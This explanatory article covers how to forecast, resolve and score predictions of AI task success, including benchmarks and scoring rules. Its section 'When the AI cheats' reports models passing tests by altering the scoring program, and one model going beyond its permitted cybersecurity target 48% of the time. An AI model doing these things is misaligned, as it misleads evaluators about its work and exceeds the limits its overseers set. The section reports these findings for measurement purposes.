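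To predict individual results, Zhou and colleagues trained an "assessor" for each of the 15 language models, a separate model that estimates whether the language model will answer a given question correctly. These assessors used the 19 numbers as input. They were compared with assessors that used the text of the question, either as averaged word vectors (lists of numbers that represent the words) or through a fine-tuned version of Llama. The table shows the average AUROC, with more weight on the more accurate language models.

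| Questions in the test | Demand ratings | Word vectors | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| From unfamiliar tasks | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| From unfamiliar benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

These figures aren't comparable with those of Ge and colleagues. Each assessor covers a single language model, so using the model's average success rate as the forecast for every task gives an AUROC of 0.5.

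The fine-tuned Llama did as well as the demand ratings on familiar tasks but worse on unfamiliar questions. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the word vectors did worse than guessing for several models. For GPT-4o their AUROC was 0.398, so they tended to give higher probabilities of success to the questions it got wrong. Words that went with easy questions in some benchmarks apparently went with hard questions in others. *Beyond the high score* (2025) notes that even a simple assessor learns weights that depend on the tasks in its training data.

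The probabilities based on the demand ratings were also fairly well calibrated. The average gap between predicted and actual success rates was about one percentage point on familiar tasks and four on unfamiliar benchmarks.

However, the predictions got much worse on unfamiliar benchmarks for the strongest model, OpenAI's o1. Its AUROC fell from 0.853 on familiar tasks to 0.710 on unfamiliar ones, while GPT-4o's fell only from 0.882 to 0.826. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to a shortage of very hard questions, since o1 answered 84% of the questions correctly. This problem would be worse for later models unless researchers add harder questions. The questions also had short written answers, so the study gives little evidence about agents that work for hours.

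Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an article about the *Nature* version of the study, claims about 88% accuracy in predicting the success of models such as GPT-4o, even on unfamiliar tasks. GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions in the 2025 version correctly, so always predicting success would be right 71% of the time. The 88% closely matches the AUROC of 0.882 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks. If it comes from there, it is not the share of predictions that were correct, and it was not measured on unfamiliar tasks.

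### What people expect from AI

Most people who decide whether to give AI a task have no assessor, so they go by what they have seen it do. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 19,000 examples, across 79 tasks, of how people use a language model's right and wrong answers to judge how it would do on other questions. These judgements were consistent enough for a statistical model to predict them.

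People's inferences were often a poor guide to what the AI could do. When mistakes mattered a lot, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse on the questions that people chose to give them. For example, a tenant might see a model explain a difficult clause in a lease and then trust it to add up the rent. That inference would be sensible if the model were a human lawyer. A weaker model would have failed on the clause, so the tenant would have done the sum by hand. So the stronger model can make more mistakes on the work it receives, even if it is better at both law and arithmetic.

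GPT-4 is an old model, but later research also found that success on one task can be a poor guide to success on a similar one. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) examined how well language models estimate the probability of facts about individual people or cases without training examples. Accuracy varied greatly between prediction tasks on the same dataset, and a model's knowledge of the subject didn't explain the differences. So a model that predicts tenants' incomes well could still be bad at predicting which of them will pay late.

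### Can AI predict its own success?

A forecaster could also ask the AI. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models estimated their chance of success on short Python tasks before trying them. On longer software tasks, they gave a new estimate after every action. The models were systematically overconfident.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports that, in every model tested, agents that had seen a proposed solution gave less well-calibrated estimates than agents that judged the task before any work began. This is surprising because a finished solution should contain more evidence than a description of the problem. One possible reason is that a plausible solution is persuasive even when it is wrong.

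A model that is overconfident by the same amount on every task could still be useful for ranking tasks, since a forecaster can subtract that amount. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports on two small agents that carried out chores through text in a simulated household. The agents had no training in judging their own chances, and they succeeded 20% and 37% of the time. The confidence they stated in the first few steps distinguished the chores they tended to pass from the ones they tended to fail, with an AUROC of about 0.83 for both agents.

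The agents could hardly tell which attempts at the *same* chore would succeed. Before the first step, the AUROC was 0.53 for one agent and 0.40 for the other. Over the whole attempt it was 0.65 for both, but the number of steps taken so far predicted success better (0.75 and 0.68). In a smaller test where one of the agents always chose its most likely output, it put its chance of success at exactly 50% before the first step on every chore.

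For an untried task, the more useful skill is telling tasks the AI will complete from tasks it will fail, so the result of 0.83 is encouraging. But it comes from similar chores in one simulated world, and the agents had already taken a step or two by the time of the prediction. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* found that language models' ratings of their own skill were comparatively unreliable when the models had only a task description.

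### Forecasting a one-off task

For a one-off task, such as deciphering a letter in a rare dialect, an assessor would have little relevant training data. A forecaster still has some options, but all of them can fail.

Forecasters usually start with a comparison class, a group of similar tasks that AI has already tried. If AI has acceptably translated 12 out of 20 letters in other poorly documented languages, that suggests a 60% chance of success with the dialect letter. But the dialect letter is also a damaged manuscript and a private letter, and AI may have acceptably translated only 30% of damaged manuscripts but 95% of private letters. The forecaster can't tell from the data which class is right.

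In research on assessors, ratings of what a question demands predicted success on unfamiliar benchmarks much better than the question's wording did. When choosing comparison tasks for the letter, the forecaster should therefore look for ones in which a translator has to work out a similar number of unknown words from a similar amount of evidence, even if they involve Bronze Age tablets. These tasks may still be too easy, because researchers can only score a translation if someone knows what the text means, so the letters with test results are probably better documented than this one.

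Another option is to split the task into steps. Suppose AI has a 90% chance of transcribing the handwriting, a 60% chance of identifying the dialect's closest relatives, a 50% chance of working out the unknown words and a 98% chance of then writing good English. Multiplying these gives a 26% chance of success.

That calculation is correct only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. Forecasters often have only the separate success rates. If two steps each succeed 60% of the time, the chance that both succeed is 36% when they are independent, but 60% when the same easy letters pass both. Forgetting a step makes the forecast too high instead. If the letter also contains a private code that AI has a 50% chance of breaking, the true chance of success is half of what the forecaster calculated. The AI may also avoid some of the steps, for example by finding an old translation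 in an archive. Ge and colleagues point out that tasks for agents often have several valid solutions that the tasks' designers find hard to anticipate.

The forecaster can also allow for more uncertainty. For a yes-or-no outcome, this usually moves the probability towards 50%. Suppose the AI's ability seems to be three units above the letter's difficulty, with a discrimination of 1, which gives a 95% chance of success. If the difficulty could equally well be three units higher or three units lower than estimated, the chance is either 50% or 99.8%. The better forecast is the average, 75%.

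For a success rate over many instances, the forecaster can give a wider range instead. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) includes a prompt for a language model to predict a benchmark score from a description and then choose a confidence label, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". A range such as 40% to 75% would be more useful, because a label doesn't show how far off the predicted score might be.

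Extra caution makes a forecast worse when the task is nearly impossible. If fire has destroyed most of the letter, AI may have only a 2% chance of recovering its meaning. A forecaster who says 30% to be safe has an expected Brier score of about 0.10, five times the 0.02 they would expect from saying 2%.

Forecasting when AI will decipher the letter also requires forecasting how quickly AI's ability will grow. At the rate Mertens and colleagues found for written tasks, 0.41 units of log-odds a year, and with a discrimination of 1, a forecaster who underestimates the letter's difficulty by two units will give a date about five years too early.

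## How is it decided whether AI has done a task?

A forecast can't be scored until someone decides whether the AI did the task. If the forecast was that AI would translate a lease acceptably, someone has to judge the translation, and two careful readers may disagree. Researchers mostly decide by running an automatic test, by having professionals compare the AI's work with a person's without knowing which is which, or by asking whether a paying client would accept the work. The choice of method can change the measured success rate several-fold.

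### Automatic tests

An automatic test is cheap to run and gives the same result every time it is run on the same work. In SWE-bench Verified, for example, an AI tries to repair software, and it succeeds if the code passes a set of automatic tests.

The tests can be wrong. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, all ones that models often failed. At least 82 of the 138 (59.4%) had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. For instance, a test might require a function name that the instructions never mention. If the tests rejected every solution to those 82 problems, a system that solved all 500 would score 83.6%. Someone who had forecast 90% could then be marked wrong despite judging the AI's ability correctly. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores, but there is no reason to expect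 this to cancel out the effect of the flawed tests.

Many tasks have several parts, so whoever scores them must also decide whether to give partial credit or count only complete successes. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a test of 122 professional workflows, lists GPT-6 Astra with a pass rate of 42.6% and a score of 73.1%, presumably because the score gives credit for partly finished work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the page announcing the model, reports 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, perhaps on a different version of the exam. So whether Astra exceeds 50% depends on the measure and possibly the exam version.

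### Comparison with a professional's work

No program can reliably judge most office work, so in *GDPval*, OpenAI researchers Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals judge it. They chose 44 mostly digital occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. People with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a price quote for medical equipment. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average.

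The published GDPval scores come from 220 of these tasks. A professional from the same occupation reads the instructions and ranks two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Each comparison takes more than an hour. In the first results, the best model was Claude Opus 4.1, whose work was rated as good as or better than a human professional's 47.6% of the time. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the top score by February 2026 was 74%, from GPT-5.2 Pro. OpenAI's launch tables for GPT-6 Astra omit GDPval, so a forecast of that model's score could not have been checked against those tables.

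Counting ties makes a large difference. GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting beat professionals in 50% of comparisons and tied with them in another 21%, so it matched or beat them in 71%.

Two human graders agreed on 71% of comparisons, compared with about half expected by chance. One grader's verdict on one task is therefore weak evidence, but an average over hundreds of comparisons is much steadier. The graders could also sometimes guess which work came from AI, because Grok, for example, occasionally referred to itself by name.

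### Acceptance by a client

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 finished projects, most of them from freelancers on the platform Upwork. The projects include product animations, floor plans and music arrangements. Freelancers spent an average of 28.9 hours on a project and charged an average of $633, though the medians were 11.5 hours and $200. Each project comes with the client's brief, the input files and the work the freelancer delivered.

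Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether "a reasonable client" would accept it as the commissioned work. The AI succeeds if a majority say its work satisfies the brief at least as well as the freelancer's. The best agent in the first results, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Evaluators judged 46% of all AI deliverables to be of poor quality, 36% incomplete and 18% corrupted or otherwise unusable as files, with some in more than one category. Failures included an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

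Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the top score had risen to 15.8% by July 2026, achieved by Fable 5. Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. These models worked under better conditions than the first ones. The original agents had an hour for each project, according to Brand and Burnham, and a budget of $30, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The July agents had up to 24 hours and $50, or $150 for Fable 5 because it costs more to run. A second agent also criticised their work so that they could revise it. The published scores don't show how much of the rise came from the models and how much from the conditions.

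Mazeika and colleagues report that their evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval. When nearly all the work is bad, evaluators can agree often just by rejecting most of it. Two evaluators who each accepted 3% of projects at random would agree 0.97² + 0.03² = 94.2% of the time. The 94.4% figure is therefore weak evidence that evaluators would agree on borderline work, which will matter more as AI improves.

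The Center for AI Safety also tried an AI judge, adjusted to accept about as much work from older models as people had, roughly 3%. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for the human evaluators, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. In one project, the client wanted a floor plan, furniture layouts and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, along with a crude and misshapen 3D model. A judge that looked only at the picture could wrongly accept such work. The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, so it could help decide which of two models is better, but not whether either has reached 15%.

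### Why the two success rates differ

In February 2026, the best AI scores were 74% on GDPval and about 4% on the Remote Labor Index. Both use work that professionals produced. Brand and Burnham describe GDPval as mostly research and writing, with answers in text or ordinary office files. The Remote Labor Index leans towards multimedia, because its creators kept projects whose results people could view on a screen or listen to. AI models were generally weaker at multimedia than at text.

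The Remote Labor Index projects also take people about four times as long on average. That probably explains little of the gap, because within the index the success rate doesn't fall as projects get longer. The Center for AI Safety gives the example of transcribing music, which can be quick for a skilled person and still beyond current AI.

The standards also differ. In GDPval, the AI's flawed work can be preferred if the professional's work has worse flaws. In the Remote Labor Index, the freelancer's work is a finished product that meets the brief, and a missing file can be enough for a client to reject the AI's version. Neither study applied the other's standard to its own tasks, so it is unclear how much this difference affects their results.

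Neither score is the share of all paid work that AI can do, because GDPval covers only tasks that need no conversation, and the index leaves out projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team. The scores also depend on which tasks are included. *GDPx* covers fields that Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) expect to bring in the most AI revenue, such as chip design and quantitative trading. The best model scored 12% on it in November 2026.

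### One model, two scores

Even with the same tasks and scoring rule, the result depends on the harness, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. ARC-AGI-3 gives an unusually clear example, though it isn't paid work. It is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which a player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. Both scores were published on the day in September 2026 when OpenAI began releasing the model.

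With the Standard harness, the model has to choose which notes to carry forward as it plays. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and compresses long conversations so that it can reuse earlier work. The gap was even larger at Astra's "low" reasoning setting, where it scored 17.5% with the Standard harness and 98.0% with the Provider Adapter harness.

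Both scores are correct. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter harness to see what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. A customer who can use those features would care more about the Provider Adapter score. OpenAI's announcement leads with 99.9% and explains the harness in a footnote. A forecast that a model would pass 90% in 2026 would have been right by that score, but the Standard result that day would not have settled it.

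Small changes to instructions can also affect the result. Patwardhan and colleagues raised GPT-5's win rate on GDPval by five percentage points, partly by telling it to check how its files looked. Before that, more than half of the PDFs it produced contained stray black squares.

### When the AI cheats

An AI can sometimes pass a test without doing the task, for example by finding the expected answer or changing the program that scores it. In June 2026 METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated the runs in which the model cheated. METR did not consider the figures robust.

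Evaluators can count a run in which the model cheated as a failure, exclude it, or count it as a success. Counting it as a failure gives the shortest horizon, and makes sense if the question is whether the model did the work. Excluding it assumes that the model would have done about as well on those tasks as on the rest, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when it is stuck. Counting it as a success gives the longest horizon, but credits the model for something an employer would not have asked for.

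The longest of METR's three figures is at least 24 times the shortest, a gap equal to about 2.6 years of progress at METR's original doubling time of 207 days. The rule on cheating can therefore affect a forecast more than the next two years of the trend. The rule's effect will also vary between models. OpenAI tested whether models given hard or impossible cybersecurity tasks would go beyond the target they had permission to attack. Without OpenAI's product safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did.

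### Feasible, typical and reliable

A single word can make a question hard to resolve, as "feasible" does in the AI Impacts surveys. A task can be feasible even if no lab has tried it, so people can keep disputing whether AI has reached a milestone, as they have with some milestones from the 2016 survey. Asking whether someone will *demonstrate* the task by a given date avoids this dispute, but forecasters must then also predict whether anyone will try.

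"As well as a human" is also ambiguous, because it depends on which humans are meant. The typical person can't translate Portuguese, so a bad AI translation would be better than that person's attempt but worse than a typical translator's. GDPval compares AI with experienced professionals. ARC-AGI-3 tested about 500 members of the public, and its baseline is the median number of moves among those who completed each level, which excludes everyone who got stuck. The success rate also depends on the standard used, even when the same people are judging, as in the worker ratings that Mertens and colleagues collected.

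A claim that AI "can do" a task may mean that it has succeeded once or that it succeeds nearly every time. A system with a 30% chance of success on each attempt has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. On SRE-Bench, which requires models to work out what a program does without seeing its source code, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If attempts had been independent and all tasks equally hard, it would have solved 96% within four. Extra attempts helped much less than that because the model kept failing the same tasks. Extra attempts are also useful only to a customer who can tell which one worked.

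### Asking experts without a test

When nobody has tested AI on a task, the only option left is to ask experts whether AI can do it. The OECD's *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests* describes an attempt to do this in July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT was released. Twelve computer scientists judged whether existing AI and robots could carry out 13 tasks from tests that certify workers in Germany and the United States. The occupations included cosmetologist, dental assistant and product designer.

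The experts' average confidence ranged from 10% for the hardest task to 92% for the easiest. Across the same tasks, the most sceptical expert averaged 30% and the most optimistic 73%. The OECD treated a task as settled if at least seven of the 12 experts leaned the same way. Four of the 13 tasks failed to meet even this lenient rule.

Part of the trouble was that the experts didn't know exactly what they were judging. One task asked for a 3D computer model without saying what the object was, so an expert could imagine a cup or a car. Tasks with short descriptions mostly got higher ratings than those with long ones, perhaps because a short description leaves out the difficulties. The experts gave AI a 35% chance of doing a manicure, which had a short description, and a 19% chance of giving a perm, which had a long one, though a manicure may simply be easier.

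The answer scale also caused problems, because it combined how capable an expert thought AI was with how sure the expert felt. It ran from "No, AI cannot do it" at 0% to "Yes, AI can do it" at 100%. In September 2022 the OECD instead asked the experts to rate AI on separate capabilities, choosing from a list of 18 the few that seemed most relevant to each task. The experts found the categories unclear and the scale ambiguous, especially about what counted as human level.

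GDPval's graders also disagreed, but they could see the work they were judging, while the OECD's experts had to imagine it. If a forecast has to rely on a panel, the panel should see what the AI produced.

### What a wrong record costs

Mistakes in the record affect forecasters' scores even when their forecasts are good. Suppose someone gives a milestone a 90% chance and AI reaches it. The Brier score is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, which is very good. Now suppose that the person recording outcomes gets one in ten wrong. Nine times out of ten the forecaster scores 0.01, and one time in ten they score (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The expected score is

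0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09,

or nine times as bad.

A forecaster who knew that AI would reach the milestone and said 100% would do slightly worse, with an expected score of 0.10. The best possible expected score is 0.09. If the error rate is *e*, the best forecast for an event that is certain to happen is 1 − *e*, and its expected score is *e*(1 − *e*). When the record contains errors, forecasters therefore score better by predicting the record than by predicting what AI can do.

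Errors that all go in one direction also distort calibration. Suppose a test rejects a tenth of real successes and never accepts a failure. AI will then be recorded as reaching about 63% of the milestones to which a perfectly calibrated forecaster gave a 70% chance. The forecaster will look overconfident, even if more forecasts are collected.

### Writing a question that can be resolved

A typical vague question is "Will AI be able to translate legal documents as well as a human by the end of 2027?" Two people could agree on every fact about AI in 2027 and still disagree on the answer. A version that could be resolved would ask whether any of the tested systems will translate at least 160 of 200 leases acceptably, under these rules:

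| What the question must specify | One way to specify it |
|---|---|
| Task instances | 200 residential leases of 5 to 20 pages, from Portuguese into English, chosen at random from a law firm's files and private until the test |
| Systems | The most capable model that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each have on general sale on 31 December 2027 |
| Conditions | Each company's own harness, with web access but no human help, and at most $50 and 24 hours per lease |
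| Attempts | One per lease |
| Standard | At least two of three professional legal translators, who don't know who did the work, consider it as good as a certified translator's version or better |
| Cheating | The lease counts as a failure if the system obtains the certified translation or interferes with the scoring |
| Source and date | A named university runs the test and publishes the result by 31 March 2028, and later corrections don't count |
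| No result | If nobody runs the test, the question is void and nobody gets a score |

The rule about corrections is needed because published scores do change. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported in early July that Fable 5 scored 16.1% on the Remote Labor Index, but the published figure later became 15.8%. The answer to a question about reaching 16% would have depended on the day someone checked.

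The number of leases matters because luck affects the result. A system that succeeds on 78% of such leases in the long run would still succeed on at least 160 out of 200 about 28% of the time. One that succeeds on 74% would do so only about 3% of the time. A larger sample would reduce the effect of luck, but it would cost more because three translators read every lease.

This precision makes the question narrower. A yes would show that AI can translate Portuguese leases to a professional standard, but it would be much weaker evidence that AI can translate wills, court judgments or documents in Quechua. Someone who wants to forecast legal translation in general needs several such questions covering different documents and languages.

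## How is a forecast about a task scored?

Suppose the university in that example runs its test, and AI translates 165 of the 200 leases acceptably. Forecasters who gave a 51%, 70% or 99% chance of at least 160 acceptable translations were all on the right side of 50%. A scoring rule turns each forecast and its outcome into a number, so that people can compare forecasters over many questions. Forecasters who know the rule can tailor their answers to it, and a badly chosen rule encourages them to report probabilities they don't believe.

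### Why honest probabilities score best

The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a public forecasting website, gives an example of a bad scoring rule, in which the score is the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened, and higher is better. Suppose Ana believes that a milestone has a 70% chance. If she forecasts 70%, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If she forecasts 100%, it is 0.70, so she maximizes her expected score by claiming a certainty that she doesn't have.

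A scoring rule is proper if no answer has a better expected score than the forecaster's true belief. It is strictly proper if every other answer has a worse one. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to weather forecasting, and to Brier's search in 1950 for a score that dishonest forecasters couldn't exploit. If a forecaster believes the probability is *q* and says *p*, the expected Brier score is

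*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The forecaster can't change *q*(1 − *q*), and (*p* − *q*)² is zero only when *p* equals *q*. Lower scores are better, so the best choice is to report the probability she believes. Ana expects a score of 0.21 if she says 70%, 0.25 if she says 90% and 0.30 if she says 100%.

*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) notes that counting how often a forecaster is on the right side of 50% is a proper scoring rule but not a strictly proper one. Ana would gain nothing by lying under this rule, but she could expect the same score whether she said 51% or 99%.

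Reporting their true beliefs is the best strategy only for forecasters who want the best expected score. Suppose ten people all believe an event has a 70% chance of happening, and a prize goes to whoever scores best on this one question, with ties split equally. If they all say 70%, each gets a tenth of the prize. If Ana says 71% instead, she beats the other nine whenever the event happens, so she has a 70% chance of winning the whole prize. Paying each forecaster according to their own score avoids this problem.

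### The log score

The log score is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is also strictly proper, and lower is again better. The two scores differ most when the forecaster is confident and wrong.

| Probability given to what happened | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
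| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 0% | 1 | Infinite |

The Brier and log scores can rank the same forecasters differently. Suppose AI reaches 19 of 20 milestones, and Ana gave each of them a 99.9% chance while Ben gave each 85%. Ana has the better average Brier score, 0.050 to Ben's 0.058, but Ben has the better average log score, 0.25 to Ana's 0.35, because the log score penalizes her one miss so heavily. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently however many outcomes there are, so the scorer has to choose the rule that suits the purpose.

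The Brier score is usually more practical than the log score for surveys of AI researchers, because a single careless answer of 0% can make the average log score infinite. The log score is better when the difference between a 1% chance and a 0.1% chance matters, as it might for a dangerous task that AI probably can't do yet.

### Forecasts of a number

Many forecasts about tasks are numbers, such as the success rate on the leases. In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), experts typically answer such questions with three values, the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). A forecaster thinks the result has a 25% chance of falling below the lowest value, a 50% chance of falling below the middle one and a 75% chance of falling below the highest.

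The quantile loss, or pinball loss, scores each value separately. If *u* is the percentile written as a fraction, *Q* is the forecaster's answer and *y* is the result, the loss is

*u* × (*y* − *Q*) if the result is above the answer, and
(1 − *u*) × (*Q* − *y*) if it is below.

Suppose Ana's three values for the success rate are 60%, 75% and 85%. The table shows her losses in percentage points for two possible results.

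| Percentile | Ana's answer | Loss if the result is 70% | Loss if the result is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25th | 60% | 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 | 0.25 × 30 = 7.5 |
| 50th | 75% | 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 | 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 |
| 75th | 85% | 0.25 × 15 = 3.75 | 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 |
| Average | | 2.9 | 6.25 |

The unequal weights make honesty the best choice here too. If Ana raises her 75th percentile by one point, her penalty falls by 0.75 when the result is above it and rises by 0.25 when the result is below it. On average, these changes cancel out when the chance of a result above her answer is 25%, which is what a 75th percentile means.

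The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) covers the whole forecast instead of three points on it. Let *F*(*x*) be the forecast probability that the result will be *x* or less. For every possible *x*, the CRPS takes the Brier score of that probability and adds them all up:

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*x*) − 1[*y* ≤ *x*])² d*x*,

where 1[*y* ≤ *x*] is 1 if the result was *x* or less and 0 if it was higher.

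Suppose Ben thinks that success rates of 60%, 75% and 90% are equally likely, and the result is 90%. Between 60 and 75, *F* is 1/3 when it should have been 0, a squared error of 1/9 over 15 percentage points. Between 75 and 90, *F* is 2/3, a squared error of 4/9 over another 15. The CRPS is 15 × 1/9 + 15 × 4/9 ≈ 8.3 percentage points.

If Ben had given only his middle value of 75%, his CRPS would have been 15, the distance between his forecast and the result. The single number would have scored better than the full forecast if the result had been 75%. But if he is right that the three results are equally likely, his expected CRPS is 6.7 with the full forecast and 10 with the single number.

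*When Stress Tests Miss the Risk* (2026), a paper on financial forecasting, shows that the CRPS equals twice the pinball loss averaged over every percentile, so LEAP's three percentiles can be used to approximate it roughly. The CRPS has the same unit as the forecast, so a scorer can't average scores for success rates, which are in percentage points, with scores for dates, which are in years.

### Turning a date into a probability

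Many respondents to the AI Impacts surveys predicted years, but a Brier score needs a probability for a particular date. Suppose a forecast gives a task a 10% chance within 3 years and a 50% chance within 10, and someone checks it at 5.5 years. Drawing a straight line between the two points gives

10% + (5.5 − 3)/(10 − 3) × 40% = 24%.

A gamma curve of the kind AI Impacts fits, with a shape of 2 and a scale of 6 years, gives 23%. Using a curve instead of a line hardly changes the result here, but it could if the two points were further apart.

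Levermore (2023) used a rougher method to score the task forecasts from the 2016 survey. He rounded each forecast down to the last probability that respondents had given, so this one became 10%. The table compares the Brier scores.

| | Straight line (24%) | Rounded down (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| AI has done the task | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| AI hasn't done the task | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Expected score if 24% is right | 0.18 | 0.20 |

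Rounding down makes the score much worse if AI has done the task and slightly better if it hasn't. Levermore says his method unfairly penalises the forecasters, which is true on average if their forecasts were about right. But if AI had done fewer than about 17% of the tasks with this forecast, rounding down would have improved their score.

Levermore rounded the probability up to 10% for tasks that hadn't reached their 10% date. A straight line from 0% on the day of the survey would instead give 5.5% at 5.5 years for a task with a 10% chance within 10 years.

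The scorer also has to decide which date's probability to use. Levermore checked the outcomes 6.5 years after the survey but used the probabilities forecast for 5.5 years after it, to allow for the time a lab may need to build a "feasible" system. Without that adjustment, the forecast in the example would have been 30% instead of 24%.

### Tasks that AI hasn't done yet

When AI reaches a milestone, people tend to look up who predicted it. Scoring only the milestones that AI has reached favours whoever gave the earliest dates. Suppose Ana gives AI an 80% chance of doing each of ten tasks by 2026, Ben gives it a 30% chance, and AI does three of them by then. Ana scores better if only those three tasks count, even though Ben's forecasts were more accurate across all ten.

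| | Ana (80%) | Ben (30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score on the three tasks AI did | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| Brier score on the seven it didn't | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| Brier score on all ten | 0.46 | 0.21 |

Ana scores far better on the three successes, but Ben's forecasts were closer to the truth overall. If forecasters knew that only successes would count, they would do best by forecasting 100% for every task, so scoring only successes isn't a proper rule even though it uses Brier scores.

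The same selection can make a group of experts look too cautious. Suppose that for each of 20 tasks, they gave a 50% chance that AI would do it within ten years, and a reviewer checks after five. Every task AI has done by then was done at least five years before its median date. If the reviewer looks only at those tasks, they will conclude that AI is beating the forecasts, even if AI has done exactly as many tasks as the experts expected by that point.

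One remedy is to score every task at a fixed date, as Levermore did with all 32 tasks. A task that AI hasn't done by then still has a definite outcome, which is "not done by this date". The date should be chosen in advance, because choosing it just after a burst of progress would again favour early forecasts.

A single date ignores a lot of information, however. A task that AI did the week before the check counts the same as one it did four years earlier. The other remedy is to score the forecast at many dates and average the results. For the forecast of 10% at 3 years and 50% at 10, the straight line gives these probabilities:

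| End of year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that AI has done the task | 3% | 7% | 10% | 16% | 21% | 27% |

If AI does the task halfway through year five, the outcome is no for the first four years and yes for the last two, and the average Brier score is 0.20. If AI still hasn't done it after six years, the average is 0.03. Adding up the yearly scores over all future years, instead of averaging them, would approximate the CRPS of the predicted date, measured in years. The sum through year six approximates the part of the CRPS that is already known by then.

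This works if the scorer can follow every task until the same date. Some tasks may drop out earlier, for example because a company stops publishing results on a test. Medical researchers have a similar problem with patients who leave a study. Waghmare and Ziegel report that two scores devised for such data, one based on the CRPS and one on the Brier score, are not proper. Proper alternatives include a version of the log score that treats "not yet" as an outcome with its own probability. In the example, the forecast gave a 73% chance that AI wouldn't do the task within six years, so if AI hasn't done it by then, the score is −ln(0.73) = 0.32. If AI does the task in year five, which had a probability of only 5.7%, the score is 2.86.

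### Forecasters who update

On forecasting websites, people can change their forecasts until the outcome is known, and forecasting usually gets easier as that day approaches. Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025), in *Individual foresight*, point out that researchers usually average a person's Brier scores over only the days when that person had a forecast. A person can therefore get a better score by waiting to make their first forecast.

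Suppose a question is open for ten days and the answer turns out to be yes. Ana says 60% for the first five days and 90% for the last five. Ben says nothing until the tenth day, when he says 95%.

| Scoring method | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Average over days with a forecast | 0.085 | 0.003 |
| Average over all days, counting silence as 50% | 0.085 | 0.225 |
| The same, with later days weighted more | 0.051 | 0.205 |

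In the last row, day 1 has a weight of 1, day 2 a weight of 2, and so on. Schuler and colleagues recommend this version after testing several on data from 9,694 forecasters and 498 questions in a geopolitical tournament. They give later days more weight because a mistake is a worse sign when the question has become easier. They also argue that someone who is right early and wrong late was probably lucky at first. Their scores are double the ones here because they add up the errors for "yes" and "no", so a forecast of 50% gets 0.5 instead of 0.25.

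That is a reasonable way to find skilled forecasters, but it is less suited to judging whether forecasts about tasks are useful. A translator deciding whether to retrain needs to know how good forecasts are three years ahead, and a very accurate forecast made in the final week doesn't help. To judge usefulness, the scorer should compare only forecasts made equally far in advance.

### Comparing different kinds of tasks

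Some sets of tasks are easier to forecast than others. If AI does 5% of the physical tasks on a list, someone who says 5% for each gets a Brier score of about 0.05 without knowing anything about the individual tasks. On writing tasks where AI does half, the same approach scores 0.25. A skill score allows for this by comparing the forecaster with a reference forecast, usually the base rate, which is the share of comparable tasks that AI does:

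skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score)/(reference Brier score).

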